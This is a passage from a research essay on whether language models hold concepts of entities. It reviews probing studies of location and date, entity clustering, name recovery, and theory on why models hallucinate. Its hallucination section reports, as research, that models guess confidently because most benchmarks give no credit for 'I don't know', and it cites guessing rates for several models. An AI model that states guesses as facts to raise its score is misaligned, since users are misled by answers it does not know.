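Frequency might also decide which entity a model takes an ambiguous name to mean. *Behavioral Testing* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple and Amazon. The models' preferences between meanings correlated strongly with the meanings' popularity on Wikipedia. The study then asked the models for a property that only one meaning has, such as the company's founding year. They were right 85.4% of the time when the question was about the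 preferred meaning and 74.5% when it was about the other.

Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards the preferred meaning, but the models may simply have known less about the less popular entity. In their control, the question named the type, as in "the founding year of company Apple", and accuracy rose to 99.0% for the preferred meaning and 85.1% for the other. The gap grew slightly even though the question was no longer ambiguous.

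All three accounts predict that common facts are easier. More text about Cornell strengthens the association between "Cornell" and "Ithaca", repeats each separate fact more often, and provides more material from which to form a concept. A more telling experiment would compare universities whose founding years appear equally often in the training text but which differ greatly in how much else the text says about them. The additional text shouldn't help much with the year if the model stores separate facts, but it might if the model forms concepts, because the model would have a better-developed representation to attach the year to. Page views wouldn't work for this comparison because they measure how popular a university is, not how often anyone writes down its founding year.

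### Facts that the text never gives

For some questions the statistics put a limit on any model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a model will state falsehoods, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern in the text would help to predict. It assumes that

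- each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely candidates and independently of every other question,
- each training example gives either that answer or "I don't know", so the training text contains no errors,
- there is only one way to write each answer, and
- the model later gets questions in the same proportions as in training.

With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method then produces a model whose error rate satisfies

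$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, $s$, is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers. $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of universities' founding years, and 200 of them are the only statement of that university's year. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. If you delete one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that university's year. So about one new question in five will concern a university whose founding year isn't in the training text. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

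If the year could be any from 1800 to 2000, a guess has a 1 in 201 chance of being right. A model that guesses whenever it hasn't seen the year will therefore get about 199 of every 1,000 new questions wrong. These errors fall on the universities whose year never appeared. They don't have to include the 200 universities whose year appeared once, because the model can memorise those. According to *Innovation* (2026), a calibrated model's rate of falsehoods is roughly the probability of meeting a fact that the training text left out.

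The calculation uses only the first term of the bound. For 1,000 examples, the square-root term is about 2.4, far larger than 0.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, it would guarantee an error rate of at least 17.5% minus $\delta$, but no one has written down founding years that many times. In practice, the theorem gives a useful bound for large sets of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, but only illustrates what happens with universities.

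Founding years aren't entirely arbitrary either. From a 1965 newspaper report about a university's centenary, a reader can infer that it opened in 1865. Kalai and Vempala's version allows for some predictability, but the bound weakens as the facts become easier to predict. It also doesn't cover mistakes about facts that the text repeats, such as Cornell's founding year. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to published articles usually appear many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them, although models have been notorious for doing so.

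A model can escape the bound by abstaining. If it gives the right year for the 80% of questions it has seen answered and says "I don't know" to the rest, it makes no errors. But if the training text never contained "I don't know", the model puts all of its probability on responses that make up only 80% of what the text would contain. $\delta$ is then 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate. Training on ordinary text pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down. Later training can increase it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on well-learned facts, and the models then stated fewer falsehoods.

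None of this depends on whether a model has concepts. The theorem applies to every learning method, and a historian with an excellent concept of every university would do no better on a founding year that no document gives. A low error rate doesn't require concepts either, since a table that stored every year in the training text and guessed at random for the rest would make about as few errors as a well-calibrated model can. Concepts could help with facts that aren't arbitrary, such as a founding year that a model has to work out from a centenary, but the theorem doesn't cover those.

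### Current models and their guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame such errors on the way developers test models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is 30% sure of a founding year can expect 0.3 points for guessing and none for abstaining. They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

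One test that does penalise wrong guesses is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it as 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When the firm launched it, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to state a falsehood than to give a correct answer. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

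$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so it is effectively a guessing rate. Leading models differ widely on it. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November 2026. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places Astra second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

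Fable answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. The model with the most knowledge on this test thus also guesses often. For LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny if its name gives its size in billions of weights, wrong answers make up only 8% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

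The rate can be low because a model declines only when it lacks the answer, or because it declines almost everything. It can also change while the model's knowledge stays the same. If two copies of a model can each give 800 of 1,000 founding years correctly, and one guesses at the remaining 200 while the other declines, the first will have a rate close to 100% and the second a rate of 0%, even though whatever represents Cornell inside them is identical. Similarly, in late October, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, nearly three times its rate at medium effort.

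High accuracy combined with a low guessing rate is more interesting, because the model then needs some internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. But that signal could be as simple as whether the name is familiar, and a person can recognize a name without knowing what it refers to.

### Answers that fit every account

If a model has concepts of entities, its errors about an entity should tend to occur together. This is hard to use as evidence because differences in how often people write about each fact can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets the city, founding year and president right for Cornell University and wrong for Cornell College. It may have a concept of the university but not of the college. But people also write less about each of these facts for the college, so a model that stored each fact separately would also tend to get all three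 wrong.

The content of the wrong answers also doesn't settle whether the model has a concept of Cornell College. A model that places the college in Ithaca, dates it to 1865 and names Michael Kotlikoff as its president may have mistaken it for Cornell University, or it may have separately associated the word "Cornell" with each of those answers. If the errors are scattered, so that the model gives the right city but the wrong founding year, it could still have a concept of the college, just as many people have a concept of their own university without knowing when it opened.

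Asking more questions would help if the answers couldn't have been in the training text, but nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can check what it was trained on. To find evidence that favours one account over the others, experimenters have to examine a model's activations and weights, or use models whose training text they wrote themselves.

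## Reading facts out of the model with probes

Most attempts to find facts in a model's activations use probes. A probe tests the first of the five requirements, that the activations contain the entity's attributes. Large models pass this test for many attributes, but researchers disagree about how much that proves.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain the latitudes of places. The usual procedure has four steps:

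1. Give the model thousands of place names, one at a time, and save the activations at the last token of each name in one chosen layer. In the smallest Llama-2 model, that is 4,096 numbers per name.
2. Set some of the names aside for testing.
3. Using the remaining names, find 4,096 weights such that the weighted sum of a name's activations comes as close as possible to the place's true latitude.
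4. Apply the same weights to the names set aside, and compare the results with the true latitudes.

The third step is usually a ridge regression. If each row of $A$ holds the activations for one name, and $Y$ holds the true values, the probe's weights are

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2$$

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit coincidences in the training names that don't hold for new ones. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the probe works, the weighted sum for "Cornell University" should be about 42.4, the latitude of Ithaca.

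Researchers usually score a probe by its $R^2$ on the test names:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for the $i$-th test name, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Because the formula squares the errors, one error of 50 degrees lowers the score as much as 2,500 errors of one degree. A high $R^2$ therefore mainly shows that the probe avoids very large errors.

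### Control tasks

A good score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model contains. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't contain these random tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag.

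A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason most later studies use linear probes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor match for real linguistic tasks, because the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read from a random model instead of a trained one. The control score must therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe.

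Giving each word a random tag also wouldn't reveal much about probes for places, because words recur in the training and test sentences but each place name appears only once. If every university had a random latitude, no probe could predict the latitudes of universities it hadn't seen. But a probe can memorise anything that many names share, such as the country. A suitable control would therefore move whole countries to random spots on the globe and keep each country's places together. If a probe learned this scrambled map as easily as the real one, it would be reading countries from the activations and learning their locations from its training labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for a different problem, giving all activations from the same position in a text one random label because a probe might succeed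 just by recognising the position.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

The best-known probes for facts about entities are in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark probed Llama-2 models, which are now long out of date, using six sets of names.

| Names | Number | The probe predicts | $R^2$, smallest model | $R^2$, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
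| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

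The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer scored barely better than linear ones. Adding a question about the location to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

The American places include colleges, such as Columbia University, but Gurnee and Tegmark give no separate result for them. In their closest experiment, they trained the probe without any places of one type, then tested it on that type. They measured proximity error, which for Cornell is the share of places that the probe puts closer to Ithaca than it puts Cornell. Random predictions would score 0.5. In the largest model, the average error over types of American place rose only from 0.17 to 0.20 when the probe had never seen the type, though the error for colleges could have been higher or lower than that average.

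Some of the names also indicate where the place is. "Ohio State University" contains its state, and about a quarter of the worldwide names came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Gurnee and Tegmark didn't filter out these cues, although Poerner and colleagues had done so for BERT.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that Llama-2 has learned more than superficial statistics and has "basic ingredients of a world model". They argued that the model represents place and time linearly, and that these representations hold up when the prompt changes and take the same form for cities as for lakes. They found single neurons whose activation tracks location or date, and holding one of these at a set value changed the decade the model gave for a song, film or book. They conjectured, but did not show, that the model uses a larger causal model of the world to make its predictions.

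Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model contains no map, only a separate yes-or-no feature $f_c$ for each country $c$, which is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could then predict latitude as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \bar{y}_c f_c$$

where $\bar{y}_c$ is the country's average latitude, which the probe learns from its training examples. It would put every French university in the middle of France and still get a high $R^2$.

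Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model has a map or only unrelated country features by training probes with one country left out at a time. If it had only unrelated country features, a probe trained without any French places could not locate them better than chance. The largest model's proximity error for the omitted country rose from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the omitted country in the right direction from the others, but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

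### The same probes on word associations

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well the same probes would do without a language model. He took Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures and replaced the Llama-2 activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. He represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, so the vector for "Columbia University" was the average of those for "Columbia" and "University".

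Probes on averaged word vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. In his replication, probes on Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, reached about 0.88 and 0.78. The word vectors thus yielded more than half the $R^2$ of Llama-2-7B, although no network had processed the names.

He also found that the vectors for places further east were more similar to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for places further west to the vectors for words such as "ucla", "purdue" and "baylor". A probe can combine thousands of such associations to estimate longitude, even though none of these words refers to longitude.

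Averaging words can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested static entity vectors of the kind that Poerner and colleagues gave BERT. These come from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that gives entities such as Columbia University their own vectors. He compared all the representations on the 5,984 places and 4,707 people among the test names that had such a vector.

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, people |
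|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match the $R^2$ of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on places and come close to that of Llama-2 on people. But Pythia's median error on places is about half that of the entity vectors. Its predictions must be fairly close for most places and very far off for a minority, which lowers $R^2$ a lot because the errors are squared.

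Barenholtz then calculated the score from predicting that every place lies at its country's average coordinates. The $R^2$ was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. So even a score of 0.9 doesn't show that a model can tell northern France from southern France. When he measured how well the probes ordered places within a country, the correlations were only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2, and 0.06 and 0.05 with the averaged word vectors. For historical figures, predictions based only on the century of death had an $R^2$ of 1.00 to two decimal places, and no representation ordered people well within a century.

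One of his further experiments is more favourable to Llama-2. He removed from its activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, and trained new probes on what was left. These probes could not locate places on the globe, but their correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Training a probe on the whole world mainly fits it to differences between countries, so its results understate how much information the activations contain about position within a country. When he also removed the part that averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

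Barenholtz also held out whole continents, a stricter version of Gurnee and Tegmark's test with countries. Every representation then did worse than a guess at the average location. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the probe was trained without any places in the Americas, its median error there was 152 degrees of longitude. This may be partly a limitation of the probe. A linear probe trained only on Africa, Europe, Asia and Oceania has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data, and a model could represent locations well in a way that linear extrapolation misses. The language models did a little better on unseen periods of history, where Llama-2 scored 0.19 and all the static vectors scored below zero.

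Barenholtz concludes that high probe accuracy, even on names left out of the probe's training, can't distinguish an internal model of the world from associations in the language model's training text. He doesn't claim that language models lack such an internal model. He tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B and left out the datasets of American places and of songs, films and books. Those two datasets matter because knowing the country doesn't help locate one American college relative to another, and knowing the century helps much less when all the dates fall between 1950 and 2020. A language model that encoded only each college's state or each singer's era could still score well, but nobody has checked whether static vectors also score well on these datasets.

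### Working out which entity a name refers to

The static entity vectors have a large advantage, as Barenholtz acknowledges, because each one is already tied to a specific entity. Someone has matched the name "Columbia University" to the right Wikipedia article before the probe is applied. Llama-2 gets only the tokens of the name and has to infer which place they refer to.

It can be hard to tell which place a name refers to, even when the name is well known. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, point out that New York State has a Liverpool, New Jersey has a Verona, and Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo. In their experiments, they added the country, province or state to every name because they expected the model to be unable to identify many places otherwise.

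Much of the location information that the probe reads seems to come from Llama-2's layers. When Barenholtz averaged the model's vectors before any layer had processed them, the probe scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as with ordinary word vectors. By layer 24, it scored 0.88 for both. The increase comes from processing the words of the name together, which a model would have to do to identify the entity. This doesn't prove that Llama-2 identifies the entity, since the model could learn associations for whole phrases, such as "Market Harborough", without connecting them to other descriptions of the same town.

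The entity vectors are also an imperfect stand-in for the word-association account. On that account, nothing inside the model represents the entity, but Wikipedia2Vec has exactly one vector for each entity, and the same vector supports predictions about different attributes. The comparison shows that associations are enough to locate a university approximately if they are already grouped under the right university. The second requirement, identity across names, is that the language model does this grouping itself, which a probe given only one name per place can't test.

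### Why word statistics contain a map

The words that appear near a place's name can indicate where the place is. De Sabbata and colleagues give the example of Loughborough and Market Harborough, whose Wikipedia articles both mention "market town" in their first paragraph and "Leicester" in their second. The two towns are near each other, so people write about them in similar words, and a model trained on those words will tend to process the names similarly.

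Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ in a text, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. Word embeddings depend on how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, roughly

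$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Karkada and colleagues assume that for words such as place names, this quantity depends only on the distance between the two places:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j))$$

Here $x_i$ is the location of place $i$, and $C$ is some function of the distance between two places. Moving both places the same distance in the same direction leaves the value of $C$ unchanged, which is the symmetry in the paper's title.

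They prove that under this assumption, for evenly spaced places, the main components of the word vectors are waves across the map. The first components vary slowly, perhaps from one coast to the other, and later ones have more peaks and troughs. A linear probe can add enough of these waves in the right proportions to get a value that rises almost linearly from west to east, as longitude does. With more components, the probe recovers finer detail. On a two-dimensional map, using four times as many components roughly halves the bound on its squared error.

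Real places aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the expected waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. The patterns in word embeddings and in a large language model were broadly similar to these waves. The theory may also help to explain Barenholtz's failures with whole continents, because waves that add up to a straight line over the longitudes in the training set don't necessarily do so beyond them.

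The map doesn't depend on texts that mention two places together. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months of the year from the statistics, and the word vectors still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" occur more often with December than with August, so the months' co-occurrences with other words contain enough information to restore the order. Karkada and colleagues argue that geography works in the same way. If so, Ithaca and Syracuse could end up close together even if no sentence names both.

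### Associations as representations

Gurnee and Tegmark infer from their accurate probes that Llama-2 has learned more than superficial statistics. The static-embedding results undermine that inference, but they don't show that the information in Llama-2 fails to represent location, since information learned from word statistics can still do so. Most people who know roughly where Cornell is learned it from words, and we don't conclude that they have no idea where it is.

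Harding's criteria also require a model to use the information it contains. Static vectors contain information about location, though it is less accurate than Llama-2's, but nothing uses that information until someone trains a probe on the vectors. A language model's activations feed into its later layers and can change its answers. Karkada and colleagues similarly argue that the geometry matters because models use it in their calculations. Their examples are analogies, arithmetic on months and decisions about where to break a line, and none concerns the location of a particular place.

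A model may also have both associations and a map, since Karkada and colleagues derive a map-like arrangement from associations alone. If their theory is right, a model that learns word statistics well will have something like a map even if no task requires one. The interesting question is then whether the model uses the map to answer questions or the map is only a by-product of training.

### Whether activations hold more than the answers

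A probe sometimes gives a better answer than the model. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the model's continuations with the predictions of a linear probe on its activations. They covered 3,142 US counties and nine statistics, and tested the probe only on states left out of its training data. For common statistics such as population, the model's own answers were as good or better. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe ranked the counties much more accurately.

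Buckmann and colleagues say that the model has latent knowledge that its answers don't reveal. But the probe also had training examples, and could have learned from them to estimate overdue mortgages from other things in the activations, perhaps a county's income or region, even if the model doesn't contain the mortgage figure. Their plots fit this explanation. The model recalled the exact population of many large counties, whereas the probe's estimates were spread plausibly around the true values without matching them. Similarly, a probe might estimate a college's founding year from its region and religious affiliation more accurately than the model's own guess, even if the model doesn't contain the founding year.

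In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model's activations show which answer is correct when the model chooses the wrong one. They averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over fifty questions from a multiple-choice test, then used the resulting direction to score the answers to other questions from the same test. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 29% when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability and 80% when they used the direction.

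The method failed on answers that a model had written itself. Armstrong and colleagues took a direction from multiple-choice science questions and used it to choose among five of a model's own answers to each trivia question. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, while perfect choices would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to format, since the model's answers were longer and more varied than the ones used to find the direction, but they didn't test a direction taken from answers like the model's own. Directions from different tests were also nearly at right angles to each other in most of the five models, so the activations don't seem to contain one general sign that an answer is correct.

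Other recent results point to smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026) tests whether a model's wrong answers can be predicted better from its output and activations together than from its output alone. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. On multiple-choice questions, adding the activations raised AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed knowledge base, the gain was less than 0.005, but predictions there were already nearly perfect.

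*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares activations with information about the prompt, such as how hard that category of question is, as predictors of whether an answer is correct. The activations improved predictions by at most about three percentage points, and made them slightly worse for obscure subjects. The paper suggests this is because correctness depends partly on the world, so the model needn't represent it at all. The model itself determines whether it answers or refuses, so its activations must contain that information at some point.

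These results are limited evidence about entity concepts, because a model could have a good concept of Cornell College and no internal sign that its guess at the founding year is wrong. But they do make it risky to explain a model's wrong answer by saying that it knew the right one. A probe that finds the right answer is good evidence of hidden knowledge only if it does better than both a probe trained on the same examples with static vectors and what can be read from the model's own output.

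### Two facts in one activation

Suppose researchers ran all of these checks on universities. They removed names that give away the location, held out whole states from the probe's training data, and found that a probe on the activations for "Cornell University" predicted both the location and the founding year better than static entity vectors did. That would establish that the model had computed both attributes, or something very close to them, from the name. It would be strong evidence against a crude word-association account, on which the model responds to "Cornell" and "University" separately.

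The success of both probes would be much weaker evidence on whether the model has a concept of the entity or only separate facts about it. The activations at the last token of a name form one vector of thousands of numbers, so everything the model retrieves about Cornell may appear there together. If training had stored the location and the founding year as unconnected facts, and the name triggered both, the two probes would succeed just as they would with a single representation of Cornell, though they might read entirely different directions in the vector.

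The question is whether the same internal state, reached from any of Cornell's names, is responsible for both answers. To find out, researchers have to change that state and see which answers change. Comparing the two probes' weights wouldn't settle the question, because a location and a year are different attributes, and even a model with an excellent concept of Cornell would probably need different directions for them.

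## One internal representation for many names

A user might ask a model where Cornell University is, when "Cornell" opened and who runs "the Ivy League university in Ithaca". If the entity-concept account is right, all three phrases should produce nearly the same internal state, and all three answers should depend on it. Researchers have looked for such states by comparing a model's activations for different names and by changing activations to see which answers change. Most of the entities they studied are people, places, films and sports clubs.

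### Assembling a name from its tokens

The tokens of a name often mean little by themselves, so a model first has to make something useful out of them. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify, from the activations at one token, that token and the ones just before it. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, they soon could not identify either word. Accuracy did not drop this way at the other tokens in the same prompts.

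Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the fragments with a representation of the whole, as if "Star Wars" were a single item in its vocabulary. They tried to list these items by searching 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences of tokens that fade in this way. For Llama-2-7b they found about 1,800 sequences, 45% of which were names or words of several tokens. For Llama-3-8b the figure was only 5%, and the method missed most of the names in the articles. The fading also happens at the end of ordinary words such as "northeastern", so it's a sign that the model has grouped tokens, whether or not they name an entity.

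As described earlier, Geva and colleagues found that by the upper layers of GPT-2, close to half of the top 50 words readable at the end of a name were related to the entity named. When they averaged the tokens' starting vectors over the whole name, only about 4% of the top words were related, so very little of this information comes from those vectors. They then cancelled the output of ten consecutive layers at the name's last token. Cancelling early MLP layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. The early MLP layers therefore supply most of the added information.

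The answer to a particular question usually isn't prominent at this stage. When attention later extracted the right answer, that answer had ranked about 1,000th on average among the words readable at the end of the name. For "Cornell University", "Ithaca" might be far down the list until a question about location brings it to the top. This fits with one state serving many questions, though unconnected facts could also collect at the same token. Because Geva and colleagues used only one name per subject, they couldn't tell whether "Cornell" and "Cornell University" lead to the same state.

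### Whether mentions of one entity cluster together

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, compared names directly. They used about 160,000 sentences containing names whose referents they knew. Some names were ambiguous, such as "Oxford", which can mean the university or the city. Some entities had several names. The experiment had four steps:

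1. Give the model each sentence twice in a row. A model can't look ahead, so only the second mention of a name can draw on the whole sentence.
2. Save the activations at the last token of the second mention.
3. Reduce them to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for the directions along which the entities differ most.
4. Check how well the mentions of each entity form a cluster of their own. The score falls if mentions of other entities lie in the cluster or if some of the entity's own mentions lie outside it. A perfect score is 1.

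The five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with varied names. Static word embeddings did much worse on both. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the start to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed at first but had separated by layer 8. The score for varied names rose from 0.30 to 0.81 over the same layers and then declined.

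These scores may overstate how well the models identify entities, because the surrounding text could account for some of the clusters. Sentences about Oxford University tend to mention professors and degrees, and the model mixes information from those words into its activations at "Oxford". It could then separate the university from the city by topic, without having a representation of either. Static embeddings ignore context, so beating them doesn't rule this out. A better control would be to check whether activations at an unrelated word in the same sentences, such as "the", also cluster by entity.

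The third step uses the entity labels to choose which 20 numbers to keep, so the result is more like the output of a probe than a map of the raw activations. It shows that a small part of the activations separates the entities well, but mentions of one entity could still be far apart in everything else the model computes.

The models had most trouble with names that look nothing alike. Sakata and colleagues measured how much an entity's names differ by averaging over all pairs of them:

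$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{L(m_i, m_j)}{\max(|m_i|, |m_j|)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of names, $|m_i|$ is the length of name $m_i$ in characters, and $L$ is the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Turning "Cornell" into "Cornell University" takes 11 insertions, and the longer name has 18 characters, so $D$ is 0.61. For "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", $D$ is 34/37, or 0.92. All the models' scores fell noticeably once $D$ passed 0.8. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for the Basque basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

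Llama-2 7B also gives less consistent answers about an organisation when its names look different. Sakata and colleagues tested 20 organisations whose alternative names were similar and 20 whose alternative names were very different. They had the model complete "X was founded in" and "The headquarter of X is in" with each name. On average, the most common answer for an organisation made up 71% of the answers when its names were similar and 39% when they weren't. They attribute this to the model's confused representations of the second group. But similar names share tokens, so a model that relied on word associations would also answer more consistently about them. Another possible explanation is that unusual names are rare in the training text.

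In a more direct test, the researchers inserted the activations for a mention into a question put to Llama-2 13B. For instance, the model had to choose whether "X" referred to San Diego or San Francisco, with the activations at "X" taken from a sentence about one of them. It chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the activations carry some information about identity that the model can use. Its accuracy was only slightly higher for entities with better-separated mentions (a correlation of 0.18).

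### Getting the name back

If the state at the end of a name stands for the entity, the model should be able to name the entity from that state alone. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested this in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They took the activations at the last token of a name in a news text and fed them back into the model as if they were the starting vector of a single token, followed by another vector they had trained to make the model write out a name. They left the model's weights unchanged, and the model no longer had access to the original text.

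The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When Morand and colleagues trained the same procedure on random sequences of three tokens, Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reproduced only 9%, so the ability depends on the tokens forming a name. How often the name appeared in the training text mattered more than how many tokens it had. These results also suggest that a linear probe like those in Feucht and colleagues' experiment may fail to find "Star" in the activations at "Wars" even though the model could write "Star Wars" from them.

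From the activations for "Rangoon", Phi-2 generated "Yangon", the city's current name, and from those for "Major" it generated "John Major". Both count as errors because the text doesn't match. But if the state represented only the city, the model could not determine which of the two names the text had used. A high score for exact reproduction therefore means that the state preserves the name, though it may also contain other information. For less famous names, the output often preserved only the type of entity and part of the spelling. "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber", and "Wenchang" became "Changsha", another Chinese city.

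Another result suggests that the name and the facts about the entity are partly separate, with the last token holding less of the spelling and more about the entity. Averaging the activations over all tokens of a name, instead of using the last one, made it easier for Phi-2 to reproduce the name. But it made it harder to get from a landmark to its country with a linear map. Morand and colleagues trained the map on 50 landmarks, and from last-token activations it led to the right country for about 74% of other landmarks.

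They also applied the method at different layers to the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". At "Lights", Phi-2 produced "City of Lights" from layer 6 and "Paris" from layers 26 and 32. At "landmark", the last layer gave "Eiffel Tower". A model that same-tracks Paris under its nickname should behave like this, but the result comes from one common phrase. A harder test would use a description that the training text never paired with the name, such as a new description of Cornell.

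### Searching for entity cells

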